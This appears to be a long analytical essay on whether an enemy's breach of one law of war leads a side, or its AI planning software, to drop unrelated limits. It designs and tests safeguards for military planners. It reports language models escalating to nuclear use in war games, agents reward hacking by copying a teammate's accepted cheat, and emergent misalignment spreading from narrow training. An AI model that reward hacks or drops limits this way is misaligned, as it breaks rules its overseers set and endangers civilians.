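- In the *lights* task, they moved a figure past five red lights. The rule was to wait for green, but each second cost them 10 cents.

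A separate group of students judged the dots rule to be closer to the dice rule than the lights rule was.

| Observer's task | Broke the rule after seeing an honest report | Broke the rule after seeing a false report | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 64% | 84% | 20.6 |
| Dots | 52% | 72% | 19.7 |
| Lights | 55% | 61% | 6 |

Seeing someone cheat at dice increased cheating at dots about as much as it increased cheating at dice, though the rules differ. Both effects are statistically significant, but the effect on lights is not. Goerg and colleagues conclude that the spread of rule-breaking depends on how similar the rules seem.

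The experiment is good evidence that cheating spreads to a similar rule, but weak evidence that it spreads less to a dissimilar one. Each group had only about 46 observers, and by a rough calculation, the margin of error on the gap between 19.7 and 6 is more than 20 points.

Goerg and colleagues also estimated how much weight observers gave to acting appropriately rather than earning money. Among those who had seen someone cheat, this weight was 46% lower in the dice task, 13% lower in the dots task and 3% lower in the lights task. A general loss of respect for rules should have reduced it noticeably in all three. These estimates are imprecise too, but they suggest that people who see a breach mostly lose respect for rules of the same kind.

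### When people break the first rule themselves

In a second experiment, with 162 new observers, rule-breaking also spread to the lights task. Each observer again saw an honest or a false dice report first and did the lights task last. In between, some did the dice task themselves and could cheat, while the others had to confirm the correct number because the computer allowed no other.

| | After seeing an honest report | After seeing a false report |
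|---|---|---|
| Free to cheat: cheated at dice | 40% | 67% |
| Free to cheat: crossed red lights | 61% | 79% |
| Unable to cheat: crossed red lights | 71% | 71% |

Seeing someone cheat at dice made observers more likely to cross a red light only if they had first had a chance to cheat at dice themselves. Goerg and colleagues explain this as a slippery slope, in which breaking one rule makes it easier to break the next. They estimate that observers who cheated because they had seen someone else do it became 67 percentage points more likely to cross a red light. This estimate is very uncertain, and the true increase could plausibly be as low as 11 percentage points.

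The table can also be read more hopefully, since more than half of the 18-point gap may come from people who followed a good example and then kept the next rule as well. Among observers who were free to cheat, those who had seen a false report crossed 8 points more of the lights than the observers who had no choice, and those who had seen an honest report crossed 10 points fewer. With 30 to 52 people in each group, chance could account for either difference.

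In the third experiment, Goerg and colleagues hired 99 people to enter library books into a database for a fixed €30. For the first 25 minutes, some workers extracted details from newspaper articles about celebrities accused of evading taxes, while others started on the books right away. Two more groups read biographies of the same celebrities, one with the tax affairs included and one without. Each desk had twenty pens on it, which nobody needed for the job.

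Of the workers who read the newspaper articles, 32% stole at least one pen, compared with 4% of those who started on the books. Among readers of the biographies, 25% stole a pen when the text mentioned tax evasion, and none did when it did not. Effort did not differ significantly between the four groups, with workers in each entering 103 to 111 books on average.

In a separate survey, people rated the rule against stealing at work as more similar to the rule against tax evasion than the duty to work hard was, so similarity could again explain the result. The groups were small (15 thieves in total), but the same pattern appeared with both kinds of text. The workers who stole the library's pens were not retaliating, since the library had not evaded any taxes.

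### What happens if Blue answers in kind

Supporters of the matching view expect Blue to keep its other limits after it has answered in kind. The second Berlin experiment casts some doubt on this. Seeing Red break a limit may barely weaken Blue's restraint on a very different matter, but breaking the same limit itself may weaken it more. Answering in kind could therefore make the next limit easier to drop, even if Blue's written policy forbids dropping it.

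Defenders of matching can reasonably answer that nobody gave the dice players permission to cheat, whereas a release is a permission. If Blue's soldiers regard a matching reply as legitimate, carrying it out need not teach them that their side ignores rules. This is plausible when Blue withdraws its promise to spare power stations that feed arms factories, since the attacks would be lawful. It is much less plausible when the reply is to shoot prisoners. Most soldiers know that this is a crime, and they would learn from the order that their commanders will set the law aside.

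It also matters who breaks the rule. In Berlin, the same person cheated at dice and then faced the red lights. In a war, guards shoot prisoners, but a cabinet decides whether to use gas. The guards might go on to rob the wounded, and ministers who approved the shootings might find gas easier to approve. But a guard's loss of restraint does not lead to the use of gas unless his superiors share it. This fits Morrow's finding that violations against prisoners, civilians and the wounded tend to occur together.

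If breaking one rule makes forces more likely to break others, Blue's refusal to kill prisoners also protects other people its forces might go on to harm. The same argument counts against a proportional reply, such as striking a protected power station, because Blue's forces would still be breaking a rule themselves.

### An enemy is not a stranger

The people in these experiments watched strangers break rules about paint, dice and taxes. Nobody had attacked them, they had at most a few euros at stake, and they could not hurt the culprit by breaking another rule. Blue's soldiers, by contrast, may have lost friends in Red's camps. Anger could make them want to retaliate, on top of any loss of respect for rules, so the experiments might understate how far breaches spread in war.

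Hostility could also have the opposite effect. Lindenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in Berlin's main train station in which people passed smokers in a no-smoking area. When the smokers looked like ordinary Berliners, passers-by were more likely than a control group to smoke there too. When the smokers looked like punks in black robes, a group most passers-by would not want to be identified with, they were less likely to smoke there than the control group. On this account, seeing people they look down on break a rule reminds people how their own group behaves.

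Some commanders appeal to the same feeling. Peeler's Lieber Institute article on reciprocity without retaliation mentions those who tell their troops to treat prisoners humanely because "that's what makes us different".

A much larger experiment found no such reversal. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, had 7,033 Americans move a circle along a forked path on a screen. The rule was to take the branch that paid 50 cents, though the other paid a dollar. Each person first watched seven earlier participants choose. When all seven had obeyed, 60.2% of people obeyed too, compared with 54.5% when one had broken the rule.

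Bicchieri and colleagues divided people into groups by whether they saw the dress in a well-known photograph as blue and black or white and gold. Seeing one violation reduced people's compliance by 8 points when everyone they watched was from their own group, and by 5.6 points when everyone was from the other group. The difference was not statistically significant.

People favoured members of their own group when dividing money, but a division over the colour of a dress is much milder than the hostility between enemies in war. The rule about the fork also had no moral content, and the experiment measured only whether people who saw it broken would break the same rule. It therefore does not settle whether soldiers who despise an enemy would copy its conduct or take pride in behaving better.

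When Blue's guards kill Red prisoners, however, other Blue soldiers see their own comrades break the rules. Both lines of research predict that violations by one's own group weaken compliance. Retaliating in kind could therefore damage Blue's discipline more than Red's original crime did.

### What surveys on war have found

Surveys come closer to the case of Blue and Red because researchers can describe an enemy's breach and ask respondents how their own country should reply. But surveys record opinions at home, not the conduct of soldiers.

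In *A Clash of Norms?*, Chu (2019) ran survey experiments in the United States on the treatment of prisoners of war. How respondents wanted prisoners treated depended on how the enemy behaved. This effect was largest among people who believed the United States had a legal commitment to treat prisoners humanely. They seem to have understood the law as a conditional promise, although the Geneva Conventions bind states "in all circumstances".

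Earlier studies had not found this effect, and Chu blames their control groups, whose members learned nothing about the enemy and had to make their own assumptions. Suppose, for example, that 50% of respondents support harsh treatment when they read that the enemy abuses prisoners, and 30% when they read that it treats them well. If people who learn nothing assume the worst, perhaps 48% of them will support harsh treatment. A researcher who compares them with the first group will find a difference of only 2 points, even though the enemy's conduct changes support by 20.

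Chilton's survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* (2015) offers "qualified support" for the idea that democracies may comply with the laws of war when they expect the other side to do the same. Chilton's poster *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law* describes an early design. In this scenario, rebels attack the capital of an American ally and then shelter in civilians' homes. The president either stops air strikes or continues them despite the danger to civilians, and respondents rate the decision on a seven-point scale.

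The rebels' conduct in this story and the American response raise different legal questions, so the study comes close to testing whether one breach excuses another. Chilton varied what respondents learned about the law, but every respondent read about the same rebel conduct, so we can't tell from their answers whether that conduct made people more tolerant of the bombing.

The broadest comparison concerns peacetime agreements. For *Individuals or Issues?*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) surveyed 1,851 people in the United States and 1,850 in Germany. Respondents read about a country that had agreed to cooperate on one of eight issues, including trade, torture, nuclear weapons, and biological and chemical weapons. In some versions, that country had broken the agreement. Respondents then said whether their own country should end the cooperation and whether it should do the same thing.

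Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer found that people were more willing to answer a tariff with a tariff than to answer torture with torture. The issue usually mattered more than a person's general inclination to retaliate, which the study measured separately. That inclination made more difference on torture and weapons than on trade. Public support for responding in kind therefore seems to depend on the act, and it is weaker for some of the acts that humanitarian law most firmly prohibits.

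These studies don't test linkage. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer gave respondents only two options, doing the same act in return or ending the same agreement, and Chu's experiments concern the treatment of prisoners. Neither study tests whether people who have read about murdered prisoners are readier to bomb a power station than people who have read about well-treated prisoners.

Survey questions can also change the answers people give. An article from UMass Amherst describes research in which Americans were more willing to go along with war crimes when nobody had mentioned the Geneva Conventions. According to the article, the related paper *Breaking Bad* shows that answering questions about committing war crimes can affect what people think counts as one. High support for retaliation in a survey may therefore partly reflect what the researcher asked first.

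### Three motives behind "they broke the rules"

Even if a survey found support for dropping an unrelated limit, it might not show why people supported it. A Blue minister who wants to bomb a power station because "they broke the rules" could be seeking revenge, asking for fairness, or predicting what Red will do next.

| Motive | What Blue wants | Limits Blue is likely to drop | What would change Blue's mind |
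|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge | Red to suffer | any whose loss hurts Red | a sense that Red has suffered enough |
| Fairness | both sides to bear the same burdens | the counterpart, or another limit if Blue cannot match | Red keeping the rule again |
| Forecast | protection against Red's next breach | those it expects Red to break | evidence that Red will keep them |

Revenge is the motive least tied to the rule that Red broke. Someone who wants revenge will prefer causing a blackout to killing Red's captured soldiers if the blackout would hurt Red more.

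Someone concerned with fairness objects to Blue being bound by a limit that Red no longer follows. Peeler's article for the Lieber Institute on the persistence of reciprocity gives the example of Ukraine, which stresses that it treats Russian prisoners according to international norms and expects the same in return. People with this motive usually want Blue released from the same limit that Red broke, but if Red mistreats prisoners and Blue holds none, they may want Blue compensated with release from a different one. Chu's results fit this motive better than revenge, since a person who only wants Red to suffer has no obvious reason to care whether the United States made a legal commitment.

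A forecast is a judgement about facts, so it should change with the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Blue sees a 20% chance that Red's government has no respect for the rules. Such a government would have an 80% chance of ordering prisoners killed and a 50% chance of using gas. If the government does respect the rules, there is still a 20% chance that guards kill prisoners against orders, but only a 2% chance that Red uses gas. Before any killings, Blue should put the risk of gas at about 12%. After them, Blue should raise the chance that Red's government has no respect for the rules to 50%, and the risk of gas to 26%.

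Then Red puts the guards on trial. If a law-abiding government would do this 60% of the time and a lawless one 5% of the time, the risk of gas falls to about 6%, lower than before the killings. A minister who was really making a forecast should now worry less about gas, though one who wanted revenge may be as angry as ever.

Even a correct forecast rarely justifies dropping a limit. If Blue expects a gas attack, it has good reason to hand out masks and move its troops. It has reason to use gas first only if waiting would harm it more than starting a gas war would.

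The cyclist who drops a flyer beside a wall of graffiti need not have any of these motives, since he has no quarrel with the sportswear shop and nothing to fear from whoever sprayed the wall. He may think it unfair to be the only one making an effort, but on Keizer's account, seeing the graffiti makes him care less about behaving well. A soldier in the same state of mind may rob a prisoner because he wants the man's watch, and later tell an officer that "they broke the rules" because that sounds better than the real reason.

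## How an AI campaign planner keeps limits separate or joins them

Planning software can turn one broken rule into a reason to break others, even without anger or greed. Its builders decide, sometimes without noticing, which facts about Red can change what the software proposes for Blue.

### What planning software does in late 2026

Most public information is about the United States. In May 2026, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that the Maven Smart System had cut the time to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. In June, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents scan intelligence and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

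Other systems work on longer plans. According to DefenseScoop's 2025 report on the Pentagon's announcement, Thunderforge combines large language models with simulations and wargames. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists it as a pilot in the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The paper also reports that Britain has tried language models in training and intelligence, and that China treats AI in military planning as a national priority. The U.S. Army article *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental planner meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds.

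In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, the best AI tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable, according to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* cautions that the vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and that "viable" meant roughly that a plan could work with the available fuel and forces, so a viable plan could still cross a limit.

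Officially, all these systems only propose options, and people decide. But a planner that generates thousands of options and shows a commander five has already rejected the rest. People may also check the proposals less over time. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America’s Decision Advantage*, argue for moving commanders from "in the loop", where they approve each step, to "on the loop", where they supervise. Both work for Scale AI, a Thunderforge contractor.

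The Department of War has promised that Agent Network will uphold legal obligations, but it did not explain in its announcement how the software represents them. The two designs compared here are therefore simplified models, not descriptions of real products.

### Per-limit conditions

A *per-limit condition* releases a limit only on evidence about that same limit. Blue's government could write one for each of its five limits before the war, stating what evidence is required, who must approve the release and when the release ends.

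| Blue's limit | Evidence needed | Who approves | Release ends after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | never released | nobody | – |
| Power stations | two independent sources show that Red deliberately struck a civilian power station | cabinet | 30 days |
| Gas | never released | nobody | – |
| Hospital ships | never released | nobody | – |
| Neutral border | Red's forces operate from the neighbour's territory, and the neighbour cannot expel them | cabinet | 14 days |

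This version assumes that Blue has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and has kept a right, like the one Britain claims, to answer attacks on civilian objects. The planner checks the table like this:

```
to decide whether Blue may drop LIMIT today:
    if LIMIT is marked "never released": return no
    if evidence about LIMIT fails LIMIT's own test: return no
    if LIMIT's own authority has not signed a release: return no
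    if that release has expired: return no
    otherwise: return yes
```

Suppose three reports arrive in March. On the 3rd, Blue learns that Red's guards have killed 40 prisoners. On the 10th, Red's missiles hit a civilian power station. On the 20th, a mine sinks one of Blue's hospital ships, and nobody knows who laid it.

The killing of prisoners does not release any limit, because Blue never releases the limit on prisoners and the killings are not evidence about power stations or the border. The missile strike passes the test for power stations once a second source confirms that it was deliberate. Even then, the planner may not propose a strike on a protected station, but it can notify the cabinet. If the cabinet signs on 14 March, such strikes become available until 13 April. The mine does not change any of the limits.

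A planner that sets separate release conditions for each limit can follow the matching view or the view that no breach releases a limit, but not the proportional view. If Blue wants to answer the killing of prisoners by striking power stations, someone has to write that link into the table of conditions, with its own test, authority and expiry date. Lawyers can then read the link and object to it before the war.

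Armed forces already manage some permissions this way through *rules of engagement*, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. Under the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's 2009 handbook for drafting these rules, a senior commander can hold back a rule until he activates it, case by case or for a set time, area or mission. Lower commanders may tighten the rules they receive but may not exceed them. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* compares the result to a Russian nesting doll, because each unit's rules fit inside those of the headquarters above. An AI planner at a lower headquarters could likewise be allowed to add limits but not remove inherited ones.

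Builders also have to decide what a planner may do when no rule covers an action. Under the IIHL handbook's restrictive approach, commanders have no authority for actions the rules do not mention, apart from self-defence. The American standing rules, which the Department of Defense (2023) released with parts blacked out, instead allow any lawful weapon or tactic that no superior has reserved or restricted. The restrictive default seems safer for a planner, since software that searches thousands of options will find some that no drafter imagined.

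### A global compliance state

A *global compliance state* is a single variable that records whether the enemy obeys the rules in general. Suppose Blue's planner starts it at 1 and subtracts 0.2 for each reported breach of any kind. Blue may drop a limit when the variable falls below that limit's threshold.

```
when a report of a Red breach arrives:
    compliance = compliance - 0.2

to decide whether Blue may drop LIMIT today:
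    if compliance is below LIMIT's threshold: return yes
    otherwise: return no
```

The thresholds are 0.9 for power stations, 0.7 for the neutral border, 0.5 for prisoners and hospital ships, and 0.3 for gas. The same three reports now have very different effects.

| Report | Compliance afterwards | Global state releases | Per-limit conditions release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners killed | 0.8 | power stations | nothing |
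| Power station struck | 0.6 | neutral border | power stations, if the cabinet signs |
| Hospital ship sunk by a mine | 0.4 | prisoners and hospital ships | nothing |

One more report of any kind would lift Blue's limit on gas, although Red has not used gas or gone near the border. Blue's thresholds set the order in which its limits are lifted, so the same three reports in any other order would leave Blue with the same permissions. The mine counts as much as the massacre, although Red may not have laid the mine. As the earlier calculation about accidents showed, an error about the least reliable limit can therefore help lift any of the others.

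The variable also produces odd results when Red's conduct improves. If Red puts the camp guards on trial and Blue's analysts raise the variable to 0.6, Red's hospital ships regain their protection, although nobody has learned anything new about the ships.

A builder might still reasonably choose this design, because commanders like a single indicator and Blue may have too few reports about any one limit to judge it separately. Someone who thinks a side loses all protection by breaking any rule would go further and give all five limits the same high threshold, so that the first breach would release all five.

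### Declaring a force hostile

In rules of engagement, declaring a force hostile resembles setting a global variable, because a single declaration can change what every ship, aircraft and platoon in a theatre may do. American troops can always defend themselves against a force that attacks or is about to attack, but only while the threat continues. Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, troops may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference book for American military lawyers, describes this as a shift in the basis for engagement "from conduct to status".

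But the declaration changes only whom troops may attack. They still may not attack enemies who are surrendering or out of action from wounds or sickness, and the standing rules still require them to follow the laws of war. Particular weapons and tactics remain under separate controls, some of which only the president or the secretary of defense can lift. If Blue declared Red's navy hostile, Blue's submarines could attack Red's warships on sight, but they would have no new permission to attack hospital ships.

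A person must also make the decision. The Department of Defense blacked out the passage on who may make the declaration, but the handbook confirms that few can. A global compliance state can change without anyone deciding that it should, because the variable can cross a threshold overnight after an analyst files a report.

Software could lose these safeguards when it records the declaration. A programmer might store the declaration as a variable called `red_is_hostile`, and a colleague on another part of the planner might use that variable to decide how much risk to civilians Blue should accept. The declaration would then loosen a limit that the admiral never considered when signing it.

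### A penalty that shrinks after any breach

Limits can become joined even if nobody writes a rule that releases one. Suppose Blue's planner gives each option a military value and subtracts a penalty for crossing a limit. It multiplies every penalty by its estimate of Red's compliance, *c*, which starts at 1:

score = military value − *c* × penalty

Then Red strikes a power station, and the estimate falls to 0.6.

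| Option | Value | Penalty | Score at *c* = 1 | Score at *c* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink a hospital ship | 70 | 100 | −30 | 10 |
| Cross the neutral border | 30 | 50 | −20 | 0 |
| Use gas | 50 | 200 | −150 | −70 |
| Raid a supply depot | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Before the strike, sinking the ship scores −30, and the planner recommends raiding the depot. After the strike, the penalty for sinking the ship falls to 60, so sinking it scores 10 and becomes the planner's recommendation, although Red has done nothing to any ship. If each limit had its own penalty, which changed only with evidence about that limit, sinking the ship would still score −30.

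An option with value *V* and penalty *P* beats the depot raid once *c* falls below (*V* − 5)/*P*. This threshold is 0.65 for the hospital ship, 0.5 for the border and about 0.23 for gas. As *c* falls, the planner therefore drops the limits in order of how much Blue gains per unit of penalty, highest first, whatever Red has done.

A reviewer who searched this program's code for a rule connecting power stations with hospital ships would find none. Testers would also miss the problem if they checked each penalty while leaving *c* at 1.

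Blue spares Red's hospital ships partly so that Red will spare Blue's, and this reason weakens if Red ignores the rules. That is why the multiplication can look sensible to the person who writes it. But the patients' lives, the law and the opinion of Blue's allies matter just as much after Red's breach. Suppose these account for 70 of the 100 points and reciprocity for the other 30. Only the 30 should depend on Red's conduct, and only on its conduct towards ships. Even if Red sank every hospital ship Blue had, sinking one of Red's would score 70 − 70 = 0 and still rank below the depot.

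A commander would probably notice a hospital ship at the top of a list. The same formula could do more damage with options that look ordinary. Suppose that destroying a bridge is worth 30 and carries a penalty of 40 for the civilians whom Blue expects to kill. Before Red's breach, it scores −10. After the breach, the planner counts civilian deaths at 60% of their former weight, so the bridge scores 6 and beats the depot raid. Bridges are common targets, so nothing on the screen would suggest that the weighting had changed.

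### Other ways that limits become joined

Blue might write a separate condition for each limit and check the evidence for all of them with the same *classifier*, which is software that sorts events into categories. For example, hospital ships can lose their protection if the enemy uses them for military purposes, so Blue's planner has to estimate how likely that is.

Suppose the classifier starts with a 1% chance that a Red ship is carrying weapons. It then picks up a radio signal that ships carrying weapons are ten times as likely to send as other ships. The chance rises to about 9%, which is too low to justify an attack. Now suppose that some of Red's soldiers pretended to surrender the week before, and the classifier responded by raising its starting estimate for all kinds of trickery to 20%. The same signal would then raise the chance to about 71%. If the planner treats anything above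 50% as proof, the ship becomes a target even though Blue never formally dropped its limit.

Some increase in the starting estimate may be reasonable, because a side that fakes surrenders might also misuse its ships. But if the estimate should have risen only to 2%, the signal would have raised it to 17%. Using a separate classifier for ships, or at least requiring physical evidence about the particular ship, would make this mistake less likely.

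In a planner built on a language model, a single sentence can join separate limits. The model works from a prompt, the text it receives before it answers. A long war generates far more reports than anyone would want to put into a prompt, so a person or another AI agent summarises them. "Red's guards killed 40 prisoners at one camp" may become "Red has violated the Geneva Conventions", and then "Red ignores the rules". Each version is shorter and covers more of Blue's limits. The third is false if Red has kept four of its five limits.

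A fixed record would help keep the limits separate. For each limit, it could list the latest confirmed breach and the latest evidence that Red was keeping it. A summary of misconduct leaves out the hospital ships that Red did not sink, but the planner needs that information when it considers how to treat Red's hospital ships. Researchers can use wargames to measure how much a sentence like "Red ignores the rules" changes a model's choices.

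Training can also join limits, because a model may learn to associate different kinds of bad conduct. Several research groups have found that training a model on one narrow kind, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on thirteen sets of harmful or misleading examples and measured eight kinds of misconduct outside the subject of the training. On average, one model moved 57% of the way from its original behaviour to the worst possible score, while another hardly changed. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no such shift. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found the effect broad but uneven. A planner that Blue trained on examples approving strikes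 on protected power stations might therefore become readier to propose other breaches. Neither study tested military planners, or whether a finished model changes its behaviour after reading about an enemy's misconduct.

### Reasons to join some limits

Blue should treat one breach as evidence about whether Red will commit others. In the earlier example, the killing of prisoners raised the chance that Red would use gas from 12% to 26%. A planner that kept its evidence about each limit separate would leave its estimate at 12%, and Blue's troops might go without masks.

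Red can also exploit separate conditions by staying below the threshold for each one. Suppose Blue's test for each limit requires two breaches within 30 days. Red could break each of the five limits once a month, commit 60 breaches a year and never meet a test. Anyone who looked at all five limits together would see that Red had stopped caring about the rules, or perhaps that it had studied Blue's table and was deliberately avoiding the tests.

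Some limits also depend on the same fact, such as whether Red's soldiers dress as civilians. A planner that tested these limits separately would have to establish that fact twice and might reach different answers.

These are good arguments for joining the evidence, but not for changing permissions automatically. In the example of the 60 breaches, the planner could alert the cabinet whenever Red appears to break three limits in a month. The cabinet could then protest, strengthen Blue's defences, or use a link that it had written and published in advance. A published link can deter Red, unlike one hidden in a scoring formula.

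### Updating the forecast without changing the permissions

A planner can use everything it learns about Red without changing Blue's limits if its builders keep two records. The *forecast* estimates what Red will do next and can draw on every report. The *permissions* state what Blue may do, and only authorized people can widen them.

```
each day:
    update the forecast from all reports about Red
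    list every option that Blue could carry out
    delete options that cross a limit Blue may not drop today
    score the remaining options, using the forecast
    if the evidence for a release has passed its test:
        send a request to the person who may approve it
```

Suppose Blue is considering an attack across a river. The attack is worth 40 if Red does not use gas and −20 if Red does. At a 12% risk of gas, its expected value is 32.8, which beats a safer attack worth 28. After the killing of prisoners raises the risk to 26%, the expected value falls to 24.4, so the planner switches to the safer attack. If Blue can issue masks that raise the outcome under gas from −20 to 10, the river attack is worth 32.2 and is again the better choice. The forecast has changed the plan twice and led Blue to issue masks, but the planner's options have never included Blue using gas.

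Rules of engagement work in much the same way. The IIHL handbook tells commanders to keep reviewing the rules as intelligence about the enemy changes. If they need wider powers, even because of new intelligence, they send a request and put the new rule into effect only after a higher authority approves it.

Separate penalties stop Red's strike on a power station from reducing the penalty for sinking a hospital ship, but a change in the forecast can still raise the score for sinking the ship by raising its military value. Suppose the planner now expects a longer war, in which more of Red's wounded will recover and fight again. The value of sinking the ship might rise from 70 to 110. Even with the full penalty of 100, that option would score 10 and beat the depot raid. The higher value would make no difference if the planner deleted forbidden options before scoring the rest.

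The drawback of deleting options is that the planner can't weigh a forbidden act against a disaster, however large. The law already rules out that weighing for hospital ships and prisoners. For a limit that rests only on Blue's promise, such as the one about power stations that supply arms factories, a large penalty may suit Blue better than a ban.

Blue also needs permission when it carries out a strike, not just when it plans one. A system like Omega sequences strikes over a month or two, while the cabinet's release for power stations lasts 30 days. A planner that checked the release only when it drew up the schedule could leave a strike in place for day 45. The planner should check again before each strike and cancel any that no longer has permission. Withdrawing a release should be easier than granting one, so a local commander could suspend the strikes at once but would need the cabinet's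 approval to resume them.

The separation can still fail if the people approving requests are overloaded. A planner that produces options in seconds can produce requests just as quickly, each probably with a persuasive case for approval. Ministers who receive forty a day may start signing them unread, and the forecast would then determine what Blue may do. Blue could cap the number of requests and require the minister to see the evidence about the limit before any estimate of military gain. Both measures would slow the planner, and Blue's commanders would probably object because they bought it for its speed.

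## How to test whether an AI planner abandons unrelated limits

To find out whether a planner treats one broken limit as a reason to drop others, testers can tell it that Red has broken one limit, count how often it then proposes to cross each of the others, and compare the results with runs in which Red broke nothing. They don't need to read the planner's code. Researchers have run language models through many simulated wars since 2024, and some of these simulations score compliance with the laws of war. None of the simulations described below makes this comparison, but several include parts that testers could use for it.

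### What war simulations have measured

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for eight imaginary nations in crises involving invasions and cyberattacks. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Developers have since replaced those models, and researchers have moved from measuring escalation in general to measuring what models attack.

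*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* adapts Rivera's code for this purpose. One model runs all six nations in a 14-turn air war, and each nation chooses up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. The list includes strikes on five kinds of civilian target, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five kinds of dual-use target, such as bridges and power plants. Each model played the game 30 times.

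| Model | Runs with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Breaches spreading from one nation to another could explain this, because every nation read a summary of the others' recent actions. But the models might have become harsher in a long war even if nobody had hit a hospital, and the experiment had no runs in which the enemy broke no limits.

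In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing states through 21 nuclear crisis games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. Each then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

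Payne ranks actions on a single scale of severity, so a model's score measures how severe its action was, but not how many separate limits it abandoned. The transcripts suggest that models can cross one limit and keep another. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign but confined the strikes to military targets and explicitly avoided cities, while Gemini threatened to launch at the enemy's population centres. These are only a few examples, and Payne did not vary whether the enemy had attacked civilians first.

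Two larger benchmarks use separate scenarios instead of long games. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and annotated by experts in military law. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a lawful recommendation in 92% of the cases where a legal constraint applied, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B did so in 31%. In some scenarios the enemy breaks the law by using human shields, but none of these is paired with a version in which the enemy obeys the law. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. The benchmark varied the country that the model advised and the wording of the question, but not which rules the enemy had broken.

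*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) comes somewhat closer to testing this, because it compares how models behave with and without coercion by an ally. The size of the effect differed by model, and framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. However, its escalation rate combines military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric and leaving the alliance, so it would not show whether coercion of one kind led a model to respond with another.

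None of these war simulations broke a single limit and measured the others. Armed forces may have run such a test without publishing it.

### How language models respond to a single defection

Repeated games are simpler than wars, and they let researchers insert one hostile act at a chosen moment. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes a demonstration in which two players each choose an amount, and each player's profit falls as the other's amount rises. In round 6 the researchers made the opponent choose 5.6, and the language model retaliated by choosing 5. In round 7 the opponent cut its amount to 2.5, and the model returned to 3.75, the amount that earns both players the most if both choose it. Because the game had only one issue, it could not test whether the model would abandon limits on unrelated ones.

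Other models recover less easily. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, ran 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1. One of its opponents always copied the model's previous move, so the model could have restored cooperation by cooperating. As rounds of mutual defection accumulated, the model increasingly mistook this opponent for one that always defects, and went on defecting. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning. An AI planner could make the same mistake in a war. If Red bombs power stations only because Blue does, a planner that reads a long record of bombing may conclude that Red ignores all rules.

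Studies of office and programming tasks give some evidence on whether one violation leads to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted on a first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem where nobody had cheated yet, compared with 32% of those who started with an empty record. The first cheat was a teammate's, not an enemy's, and both problems involved the same rule, so the experiment is closer to a test of matching limits than of unrelated ones. The effect also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 always followed the rule.

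Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models pairs of histories that differed in one earlier item. Their paper, *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, found that a legitimate exception made a later violation of the same kind more likely, while an exception to a different rule usually had less effect. The paired histories are the most useful part of the study for testing Blue's planner.

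### Breaking one limit at a time

The tester needs a war that is identical in every run except for one report. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a simple design that would work here. Each model reads nine fixed rounds of a crisis and decides only the tenth, so its earlier choices cannot affect the situation it faces. The study varied only the language of the prompt. For Blue's planner, the tester would instead vary one report in the record of the first nine days.

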